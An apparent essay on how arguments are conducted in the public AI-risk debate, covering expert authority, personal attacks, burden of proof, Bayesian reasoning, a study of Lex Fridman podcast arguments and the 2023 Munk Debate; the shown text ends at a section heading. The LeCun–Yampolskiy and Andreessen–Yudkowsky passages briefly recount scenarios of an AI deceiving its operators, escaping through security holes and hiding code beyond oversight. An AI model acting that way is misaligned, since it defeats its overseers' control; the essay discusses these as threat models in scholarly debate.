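# Standards of argument in the public debate about AI risk: expert authority, personal attacks and the burden of proof

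## The debate and the ideas needed to judge its arguments

The public debate about AI risk is about how soon artificial intelligence will match or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, whether it could then bring humanity to ruin, and what governments and companies should do about it. Computer scientists, company heads, philosophers and journalists argue about these questions in interviews, newsletters, public letters and social media posts. Worriers think advanced AI poses a serious risk, while sceptics think the risk is overstated. Few listeners can check either side's technical claims, so much of the argument is about who is speaking, what they stand to gain, and which side has to prove its case.

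At the end of October 2023, for example, Max Tegmark, a physicist prominent among those worried about AI risk, addressed a public post to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a leading sceptic. DailyAI reported that Tegmark asked for "arguments rather than acronyms". He also thanked two politicians, Rishi Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen, for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments of "Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis & Amodei". LeCun replied that the people doing the lobbying were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a passage that Futurism quoted, he accused them of attempting "regulatory capture", which means shaping an industry's rules to suit its dominant firms. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported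 his warning that, if they succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

Those few lines contain three kinds of argument. Tegmark cited experts, four of them scientists and three the heads of AI companies. Both men questioned motives. Tegmark hinted at lobbying, and LeCun turned the hint into a charge against three of the people on Tegmark's list. Tegmark also put the burden of proof on LeCun by treating the worriers' arguments as standing until somebody refutes them. It is hard to say offhand how much any of this should persuade a bystander. The list of names is impressive, but LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, as VentureBeat noted.

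Three years later, people are making the same kinds of argument in a rougher tone. In September 2026, International Business Times appealed to expert authority in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* placed the burden of proof on the worriers, after Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. LeCun called Amodei "deluded" in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Worriers can be just as personal. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) told Pinker, a psychologist and sceptic, that his public writing on the subject was "dishonorable".

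### Four claims that debaters run together

To weigh such moves, readers need to know what they are meant to support, and the debate's vocabulary makes that unclear. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical study of the sceptics' case, defines AGI more loosely, as a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, similarly to humans. A system could meet the looser definition but not the stricter one, so two people may agree about everything it can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not be AGI, since a machine that only sped up medical and military research might well qualify.

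The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" broadly, to mean the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which there is no recovery. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to keep the term for extinction, because that is what most people in the AI debate have in mind. A person's probability for existential catastrophe in Ord's sense must be at least as high as their probability for extinction, so a worrier who gives the first and a sceptic who gives the second may not disagree at all. Swoboda and colleagues also find that both camps use terms loosely. Bengio, a worrier, appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, while Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on extinction, moves between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks".

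A larger confusion concerns the conclusion itself. Debaters run together four claims:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI is near.
3. AGI is dangerous enough to be an existential risk.
4. The danger justifies drastic action now.

People accept some of these and reject others. In remarks printed by VentureBeat in 2023, LeCun complained of tech leaders who believe that superhuman AI is "just around the corner". He was denying that it is near, which is compatible with its being possible. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts the danger because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, report that the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects the dangers to come gradually and leave time to change course. That is a reason against drastic action now, but one could accept it and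 still think the eventual danger very great. Hinton's remark in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate" is about danger and timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in 2023 for air strikes on data centres that exceed agreed limits on computing power is about action. Hinton's figure supports Yudkowsky's policy only with many further premises about what would work and what harm it would do.

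The later claims also do not all depend on the earlier ones. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, which typically assumes AGI, an AI system pursues its own goals against human interests. The second, which typically does not, is accident or misuse, for instance by people who want biological or chemical weapons. They cite an experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A sceptic who shows that AGI is far off therefore still has to address accident and misuse.

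The same sorting helps with the 2023 exchange. Turing, who died in 1954, could have a view on whether thinking machines are possible and perhaps on whether they would be dangerous, but he knew nothing about the systems that Tegmark's contemporaries use to judge how near AGI is. LeCun's charge of regulatory capture mainly concerns what to do about AI. If true, it is a good reason to distrust the rules that the three companies want, but a much weaker reason to think AI is safe.

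### Locke's names for the moves

Debaters often answer moves like these with a Latin label, and three of the labels appear together in John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690, book IV, chapter 17). Locke lists four sorts of argument that people use to win the assent of others, or at least to "silence their opposition". In an *argumentum ad verecundiam* (an appeal to modesty), a speaker cites people known for their learning, eminence or power, so that anyone who disagrees looks insolent. In an *argumentum ad ignorantiam* (an appeal to ignorance), the speaker requires the opponent to accept the proof offered or give a better one. In an *argumentum ad hominem* (an argument to the person), the speaker tries to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". This last name was already current when Locke wrote. Locke thought that only the fourth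 sort, the *argumentum ad judicium*, brings real instruction, because it uses proofs drawn from "the foundations of knowledge or probability".

Locke's reasons are that respect for a man does not make him right, that an opponent's failure to think of something better does not make him right either, and that exposing another person's error does not by itself establish one's own view. He did allow that such arguments may dispose a person to receive the truth. The reference entry *Fallacies 3* treats an argument in Locke's sense as pressure on an audience, which fairly describes a post to thousands of followers.

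Two of the labels have since changed their meaning. An ad hominem argument now means answering a claim by pointing to the character, interests, consistency or group of the person who makes it. An argument from ignorance now means concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Locke's senses still fit the 2023 exchange rather well. Tegmark's list of names is an appeal to modesty, and his challenge to LeCun to come up with arguments is almost exactly what Locke meant by *ad ignorantiam*. LeCun's reply is ad hominem in both the modern sense and Locke's. He attacks the motives of three men, and he also takes a principle from Tegmark's own post, that lobbying discredits a case, and applies it to people Tegmark had offered as authorities.

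### The trouble with calling an argument a fallacy

Modern textbooks list all three moves as informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is an argument with an invalid form. For example, "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is invalid whatever one substitutes for rain and streets. An informal fallacy fails because of its content or use, although its form may look sound. A critic therefore has to look beyond the form to find one, and it is not obvious what to look for.

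Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015), in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, present this difficulty as a dilemma they call the Fallacy Fork. If a fallacy is defined strictly, as an inference that claims to be conclusive, it is clearly bad, but hardly anyone commits it. Few people would say that a man's case against climate change must be wrong because he belongs to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If a fallacy is defined loosely, as a consideration that makes a claim somewhat more or less credible, examples are everywhere, but many of them are reasonable. A lawyer may tell a court that a witness shares an interest with the defendant, and readers have good reason to look more carefully at a drug trial if the manufacturer pays the researchers. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published data that seemed to show psychic powers, many sceptics distrusted the results before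 looking at them closely, because they knew of his sympathy for the paranormal. Their suspicion did not refute the results, but it led people to check them. Replications then failed, and critics found serious flaws in his methods.

Their treatment of arguments from ignorance is the most instructive, because it compares two arguments of the same form. The first is that the satanic cults described in "recovered memories" did not exist, since nobody has found any trace of them. The second is that evolution did not happen, since many intermediate fossils are missing. Cults that killed and ate newborn babies would have left bodies or reports of missing children, so the lack of evidence counts heavily against their existence. Fossils form only under rare conditions, so gaps in the record are to be expected even if evolution happened. Appeals to authority also vary in strength, depending on the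 expert's field and track record and on how many other experts agree.

Boudry and colleagues conclude that the word "fallacy" does more harm than good because anyone can use it to cut a discussion short. They note that people who deny climate change call it an appeal to popularity when somebody cites the consensus of expert panels. They suggest instead asking anyone who brings up an opponent's background exactly how it bears on the matter. In a later essay, *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist (except in textbooks)*, Boudry (2026) describes himself as a "fallacy apostate".

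His title overstates the case. A type of argument can have good instances without its bad ones being few, and the 2015 paper itself describes how the bad ones escape detection. A speaker who only mentions that an opponent is on some company's payroll leaves the audience to draw the conclusion, and can deny having drawn it. Tegmark's phrase about corporate lobbying works this way, since it suggests without quite stating that LeCun's opinion belongs to Meta. The point about degree still holds. As Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy* puts it, there is almost always a continuum from weak arguments to strong ones. Labeling a type of argument doesn't show where a particular use of it falls on that continuum, so each use has to be judged on its strength.

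### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory supplies the scales. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 75% amounts to odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, states how evidence should change them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before one counts the evidence under discussion, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

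P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and P(not-H | E) equals P(not-H) × P(E | not-H) / P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

Boudry and colleagues give the example of a man who eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later. They don't attach numbers to it, so the ones here are invented. Before he felt sick, the odds that the mushroom was poisonous were 1 to 20, or about 5%. A poisonous mushroom makes people sick 80% of the time, while people who eat a harmless one fall sick in the same few hours 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 80/2 = 40. The posterior odds are 1/20 × 40, or 2 to 1, so the probability of poison rises from about 5% to 67%.

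Now suppose the same man is on an aeroplane and gets airsick on 40% of flights. His chance of sickness is 40% if the mushroom is harmless and 88% if it is poisonous, since either the flight or the poison can make him sick. The ratio drops to 2.2, the posterior odds to about 1 to 9, and the probability of poison to 10%. The same symptom is now much weaker evidence of poison because it has another likely explanation. He would still be wise to leave the rest of the mushroom alone, because a probability can be high enough to justify caution even when it is much too low to justify belief.

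The three moves of the AI debate are fairly easy to express as likelihood ratios. An expert's warning supports a claim to the extent that the expert would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. A financial motive to give the warning in either case pushes the ratio towards 1. At 1, the warning is not evidence either way, so the listener returns to the prior odds and has no new reason to think the claim false. The absence of proof is also evidence, and its ratio depends on how likely proof would be by now if the claim were true. That likelihood is different for the cults and the fossils.

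The rule allows the ratios for separate pieces of evidence to be multiplied only if the pieces are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. The opinions of seven experts who have read one another's work don't meet that condition. In most disputes that matter, the inputs are also guesses, and Boudry and colleagues doubt that a calculation will often give a clear verdict. Hinton gave his 10% figure while saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". But people who can't agree on a final probability can often still agree on whether the ratio for a given piece of evidence should be nearer 2 or nearer 40, and much of the quarrel over experts, motives and proof is about the size of these ratios.

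## How the debate is conducted, and what the two sides disagree about

The quarrels over experts, motives and proof rest on a disagreement about AI itself. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify that disagreement by analysing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews with scientists, company heads and others. They used nearly all of the first 493 episodes, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them. On each task, two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version.

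This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 87 of the 209 as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. Optimists here are roughly those who are sceptical of the risk, and pessimists are roughly those who worry about it.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five types. A factual premise describes how things are or have been, such as LeCun's claim that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. A forecast describes what will happen. A causal premise describes what causes or prevents something, such as Yudkowsky's argument that an AI able to find security flaws would be able to reach the internet. An evaluative premise describes something as good or bad. A definitional premise specifies what a word covers, as when the investor Marc Andreessen classed claims that nobody can test as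 religious speculation rather than science.

Speakers state nearly all of their facts and forecasts, but leave about 40% of their definitions and slightly more of their value judgements unstated. The models filled in the unstated ones by working out what a speaker must have assumed for the argument to make sense.

To find where the two sides disagree, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. The models classified 82% of the remaining 9,182 pairs as incompatible, meaning that one person could not hold both conclusions. The models then searched for divergences, which are places where the two arguments make incompatible claims about the same thing. A root divergence does not depend on any other divergence in the pair, while a derivative one would disappear if the speakers settled its root. For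 example, two people might disagree about whether a bridge will carry a lorry because one thinks the bridge is steel and the other thinks it is timber. The material is the root divergence because agreeing on it would also settle their disagreement about the lorry.

The researchers compared each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises in the two arguments. Counting roots alone would mislead, because guests state more facts than anything else and so have more facts to disagree about. If disagreements were spread randomly across premises, the two columns below would match.

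| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for the small remainder. Forecasts cause more than twice as much disagreement as their number would suggest, and facts cause about half as much. Two-thirds of the roots of disagreement are about what will happen or what causes what. Values matter less than people who see the debate as a clash of worldviews might expect. The method can detect them, since value judgements made up a third of all divergences when Koçak and colleagues applied it to arguments about AI companions, although that sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the excess. In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone made up nearly half of the roots.

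Koçak and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts". Nearly one in five root causes of disagreement about existential risk are factual, and a single disputed fact can matter a lot.

The models also grouped the causal stories that each side tells. Twelve speakers told a version of the pessimists' main story, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Ten told the optimists' main story, that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near term. A person could easily believe both, since one is about danger and the other about timing.

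### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The researchers' main example pairs LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody will be able to control superintelligent AI. The two appeared on the podcast in separate episodes. LeCun concluded that the catastrophic risks are overstated and can be managed through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that the control problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and he compared a permanent guarantee of safety to a perpetual motion machine.

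LeCun expects AI to improve in small steps, with engineers building a system as smart as a cat, fitting it with guardrails, and then moving on to smarter systems. He points to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without starting from a general principle of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI at once, so he thinks people can use the good systems against any that go rogue. He predicts that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

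Yampolskiy thinks permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. An existential catastrophe caused by a bug could not be undone. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it, especially when the program can rewrite itself. Such a program could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover them.

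The models found seven divergences between the two men and marked three of them as roots:

- a forecast: whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- a causal claim: whether good AI systems can contain rogue ones, so that people recover from failures
- a factual claim: whether the historical pattern of countermeasures applies to a risk that allows no second chance

The other four come from the forecast. They are about guardrails, obedience, whether a better system is a safer one, and whether the right comparison is the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine.

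This improves on listening to the two interviews, but the three roots are less independent than their labels suggest. In both the causal and the factual root, the models set LeCun's premise against the same premise of Yampolskiy's, that there is no second chance. LeCun hardly needs to deny that premise, since an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. He doubts that a failure would get that far before somebody stopped it. Both roots therefore depend on whether smaller failures would come first and whether people would catch them. The forecast is about nearly the same question, so the two men may have one large disagreement rather than three.

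Yampolskiy and LeCun also apply different standards of safety. Yampolskiy denies that anyone can guarantee permanent safety, while LeCun claims only that the risks are manageable. Airlines manage the risk of crashes but can't guarantee that no aircraft will ever crash. If AI were like that, both could be right, but they would still have to settle how much safety is enough when the worst outcome is extinction.

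A second pair in the study, Andreessen and Yudkowsky, disagree about standards more openly. Andreessen argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof and that the case for existential risk contains nothing testable. He also thought the case contradicted itself by imagining machines clever enough to destroy the world but liable to be derailed by a bug in their code. Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might deceive its operators, escape through security holes and improve itself on unmonitored computers. The models' analysis traced the disagreement to whether the arguments for existential risk have testable content and whether the escape scenario makes sense. Koçak and colleagues comment that the apparent dispute about the future is partly about which claims may count as evidence.

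The researchers acknowledge that their five types do not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief. Citing an expert, questioning a motive and assigning the burden of proof are all ways of arguing about what justifies a belief, so the percentages in the table show little about how often debaters make these moves. Another result may weakly reflect the burden of proof. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The researchers suggest that pessimists felt they had to argue at greater length, but a difference of less than half a premise is weak evidence for that.

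### How far the map can be trusted

All of this comes from one podcast. Fridman chooses the guests, who are willing to talk for two or three hours to a host who knows the field. Their reasoning is probably fuller and politer than what the same people post online. Most of the pairs never spoke to each other, and Koçak and colleagues note that clarifications and concessions in a real conversation can remove some divergences and create others.

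The machine reading is another weak point. Two doctoral students extracted arguments by hand from thirty of the summaries, then judged the models' extractions from the same thirty. In November 2025 one or both had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. In June 2026 they accepted 196 of 200 from a newer version of the output without reservation. These results are reassuring about the extraction. But the models had also written the summaries, and the figures in the table depend on a later stage that the students did not check, in which the models compared arguments and picked out the roots.

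Finally, the study covers only the reasons that people give. A guest might offer a forecast but be moved mainly by dislike of large technology companies or by enthusiasm for progress. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers unstated values. They also point to an earlier project in which experts with opposing views discussed the question together for months, and which also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models. The second reply is stronger, because their method can recover the values that an argument depends on but not what drew the speaker to it.

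### The Munk Debate

Four of the best-known figures in the field debated in person on 22 June 2023, at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

In this series the audience votes before and after the debate, and the side that gains support wins. About 67% supported the resolution at the start. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing towards the opponents and names them the winners. On those figures, the side worried about AI lost even though about 64% of the audience still supported the resolution at the end. Other accounts put the final vote slightly lower.

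Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, which does not follow from the swing. If one person in ten on each side had switched, 6.7% of the audience would have moved one way and 3.3% the other, giving a net swing of 3.4 points even though 10% had changed their minds. Scoring by swing also favours the side that starts in the minority, because the other side has more supporters to lose. The vote itself was unreliable too. Attendees reported that the voting page failed at the end, and the organisers collected votes by email afterwards, so the two counts may come from different groups of people.

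Mitchell and LeCun opposed the resolution for different reasons. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary posted after the event, describes Mitchell's central view as the claim that superhuman AGI is too far off to take seriously for now. She told the audience that one could acknowledge the advances in AI without "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". LeCun expected superhuman machines but thought people would keep them under control. Evidence against one of these arguments would therefore not count against the other.

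The resolution gives no date, and a dam that will burst in fifty years is already a threat to the town below it. It also leaves unclear whether "threat" means the danger that remains after people take precautions or the danger if they take none. Two people could therefore agree about what AI would do without precautions and still vote on opposite sides. LeCun argued that there is no existential threat because people will solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it.

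The speakers also drifted away from the resolution. All four talked at times about which policies would be good or bad. In her opening and closing statements, Mitchell also suggested that talk of existential risk is itself harmful because it distracts from misinformation, bias and other present problems. She again combined this argument with doubts about the risk itself in an April 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She said the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that concentrating on it "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". A listener who agrees with her about the effects of discussing the risk may come away feeling that the risk has been shown to be unlikely.

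### The distraction argument

Mitchell is in good company. A 2023 editorial in Nature, the philosopher David Thorstad, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch have all made some version of the complaint. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation; it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their legislation at future AI.
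2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues challenge its premises. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and set off the worries. Technology executives are prominent in policy discussions, but so were executives in the tobacco and energy industries, who usually played risks down. Google took an image generator offline in February 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, so it does not seem to want people to think only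 about the distant future. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum. Interest in one danger from AI can spill over into others, and a rule written to address present harms may also reduce future ones. They rely on Grunewald (2023), who found that Google searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew while concern about existential risk was rising. They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

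Their objections show that defenders of the distraction argument have not proved their case, but they fall short of showing that the case is wrong. Newsom's veto is one decision by one governor. The evidence from searches and funding has the same weakness that Swoboda and colleagues find in the evidence about investment. ChatGPT may have raised interest in everything to do with AI, in which case interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Trends alone cannot settle what would have happened otherwise. (One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That is a reason to check the examples for selection, and anyone can do so.)

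*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

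This is the best evidence available on the point, and it counts heavily against the idea that frightening headlines crowd out the public's ordinary worries. It is less relevant to institutions, because a person can worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has time for a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a fixed sum to give away. Critics who say that existential risk has captured the attention of ministers or donors are making a claim about how institutions use their time and money, which a survey of public concern doesn't test.

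### Why a harmful topic can still be a real danger

Even if talk of existential risk does take attention away from present harms, as critics say, that is no reason to think the risk is small. Real dangers also distract from other real dangers, so the talk is about as likely to distract people if the danger is real as if it is imaginary. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Likewise, a worrier who answers a sceptic by warning that complacency could get people killed has given no reason to think the risk is large, because the warning assumes the worrier is right about the risk, which is the point in dispute.

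There is an exception when talking about a danger changes how large it is. A warning may lead people to take precautions, which makes the harm less likely. Warnings can also increase the danger. The Nature editorial argued that the doomsday narrative feeds a race between nations to develop AI, including military AI, and so makes catastrophic conflict more likely. If that is right, it is a good reason to talk differently, but it is also a reason to think AI more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, so it cannot be used to argue that the danger is small.

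Effects do bear on what people should discuss and fund, because time and money are limited. But setting priorities requires an estimate of how likely and how bad each problem is. A listener who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will think a day of hearings on the subject worthwhile, while one who puts it at one in a billion will think the day wasted. The distraction argument persuades people who already think the risk negligible, but it gives nobody else a reason to think so. It can supplement an argument about probability, which Mitchell also offered when she maintained that superhuman AI is a long way off.

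The models in the podcast study paired two arguments whose conclusions they classified as incompatible, but they found no conflict between the premises. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, argued that talk of aligning AGI distracts from immediate problems such as job losses. Paul Krugman, an economist, argued that automation today is no different in kind from past shifts. Krugman's premises were all about whether machines are taking jobs, and Ng's were about which problems deserve attention.

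### How online arguments turn personal

Most of the public argument about AI takes place in writing, between people who may never meet, and it often turns into attacks on the speaker. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied how this happens on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The discussions cover many subjects and do not focus on AI. Moderators delete rude or hostile comments, which the forum's rules forbid, and this gave the researchers a ready supply of personal attacks to examine along with the comments that came before them.

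People attacked each other even there, where everyone had come to hear objections and risked having a comment deleted. A neural network given only the preceding comments predicted whether a personal attack would come next well above chance, but far from perfectly. The wording of an exchange has often changed before the insult, so a reader who sees only the insult may misjudge who lowered the tone. In the 2023 exchange between Tegmark and LeCun, for example, LeCun made the blunter accusation, but Tegmark had brought up lobbying first.

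## When one expert's word is evidence

People worried about AI risk often quote Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio and has since won a Nobel Prize. He has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next three decades at 10–20%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) cites that estimate and gives five experts' answers to the question in its title. Three said no. Hardly anyone who hears Hinton's figure can check it, so listeners have to decide how much weight to give it simply because it comes from him.

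### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *On a razor's edge*, gives the appeal to expert opinion a simple form. A source is an expert in a subject that includes some claim; the source asserts the claim; therefore the claim is true. Walton regards such arguments as defeasible, meaning that a listener may reasonably accept the conclusion for now but must be ready to give it up. In his view the appeal becomes fallacious when somebody treats the expert's word as beyond question. He lists six questions for a critic to ask:

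1. Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert?
2. Field: is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs?
3. Opinion: what did the source say that implies the claim?
4. Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable?
5. Consistency: does the claim agree with what other experts say?
6. Backup evidence: does the source have evidence for it?

Hinton has very strong credentials as an expert on neural networks. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, credits him with helping to popularise backpropagation, the standard method of training these networks, and with co-writing the 2012 AlexNet paper that set off the current AI boom. But it is unclear whether a forecast of human extinction belongs to the field of neural networks or to any other.

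Hinton's opinion is hard to pin down because he has given more than one figure. One is 10–20%. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives his "independent personal assessment" as more than 50%. The two figures are compatible if the higher one is his own reading of the evidence and the lower one is his estimate after allowing for colleagues who disagree. If so, anyone who averages Hinton's 10–20% with LeCun's much lower estimate counts LeCun's doubts twice.

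Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak openly about the dangers of AI, according to a video script by a writer called jai. That counts in favour of his trustworthiness, though it doesn't prove him right.

Walton does not think that merely asking one of these questions always defeats the argument. In Carneades, a computer system for evaluating arguments, a person who cites an expert must produce the expert's evidence on request. A critic who calls the expert unreliable, or says that other experts disagree, must back this up, or the argument stands. This seems fair, because people expect experts to have evidence, and unsupported insinuations are easy to make.

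Hinton's supporters can only partly meet their share of the burden. He has reasons for worry, including how well backpropagation works compared with the brain. But he has also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, so his evidence supports worry more than it supports any particular number. His critics can easily meet their share on consistency, since LeCun and Andrew Ng both disagree with him. In Carneades, that disagreement would defeat the appeal to his authority. This is too harsh, because when a second doctor disagrees with the first, the first opinion loses some force but doesn't become worthless.

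Walton also distinguishes rebutters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutters, which only show that a given reason doesn't support the conclusion. This distinction helps in assessing personal attacks. If an object looks red, that is a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that reason, though the object may still be red. Similarly, if someone proved that Hinton was dishonest, that would undercut the appeal to his word but wouldn't show whether AI is safe.

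### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Walton's questions test one appeal at a time. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between two experts, as anyone does who listens first to Hinton and then to LeCun. He lists five kinds of evidence that such a person might use:

1. the arguments that the two experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
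4. evidence of interests and biases
5. track records

Laypeople often can't judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. Hinton's point about backpropagation is esoteric. LeCun's comparison of AI with the turbojet is less so, since anyone can ask whether a failed jet engine is much like a failed superintelligence. A layperson who can't judge the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and may infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He warns that a quick and confident manner is a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too.

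Partisans are bad judges of whether one side has answered the other. Yudkowsky and Soares's website, for example, describes some sceptical scientists as waving concerns about AI aside "without articulating much in the way of counterargument". This is a poor description of LeCun, who gave several counterarguments on Fridman's podcast.

On agreement from others, Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that a second expert sometimes adds nothing. Let X be the first expert's saying that H is true and Y the second expert's saying so. The likelihood ratio for both together is

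P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

If the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, the second fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. This applies to a disciple who repeats everything a guru says. It also applies to someone who repeats the guru's opinions only 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. The second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert might have caught the first expert's mistake, either by working from separate evidence or by testing the first expert's reasons.

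Bengio meets this condition at least in part. In the month that Hinton left Google, Bengio published his own essay on how dangerous AI systems might arise, which suggests that he had thought the matter through himself. But he and Hinton have known each other's work for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

Credentials give no reason to trust one side over the other. Hinton has a Nobel Prize that LeCun lacks, but both men won their prizes for work on neural networks, and no institution certifies anyone's ability to predict extinction. The experts' interests could bias them in different directions and need a separate discussion.

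Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because statements that are esoteric now may become easy to check later. Few people can work out in advance that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% risk of human extinction can't be checked this way. If extinction happens, nobody will be alive to check, and if it hasn't happened after twenty-nine years, his estimate may still have been right. Laypeople can therefore judge his track record only from his predictions about other matters.

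### How far a single "yes" should move a listener

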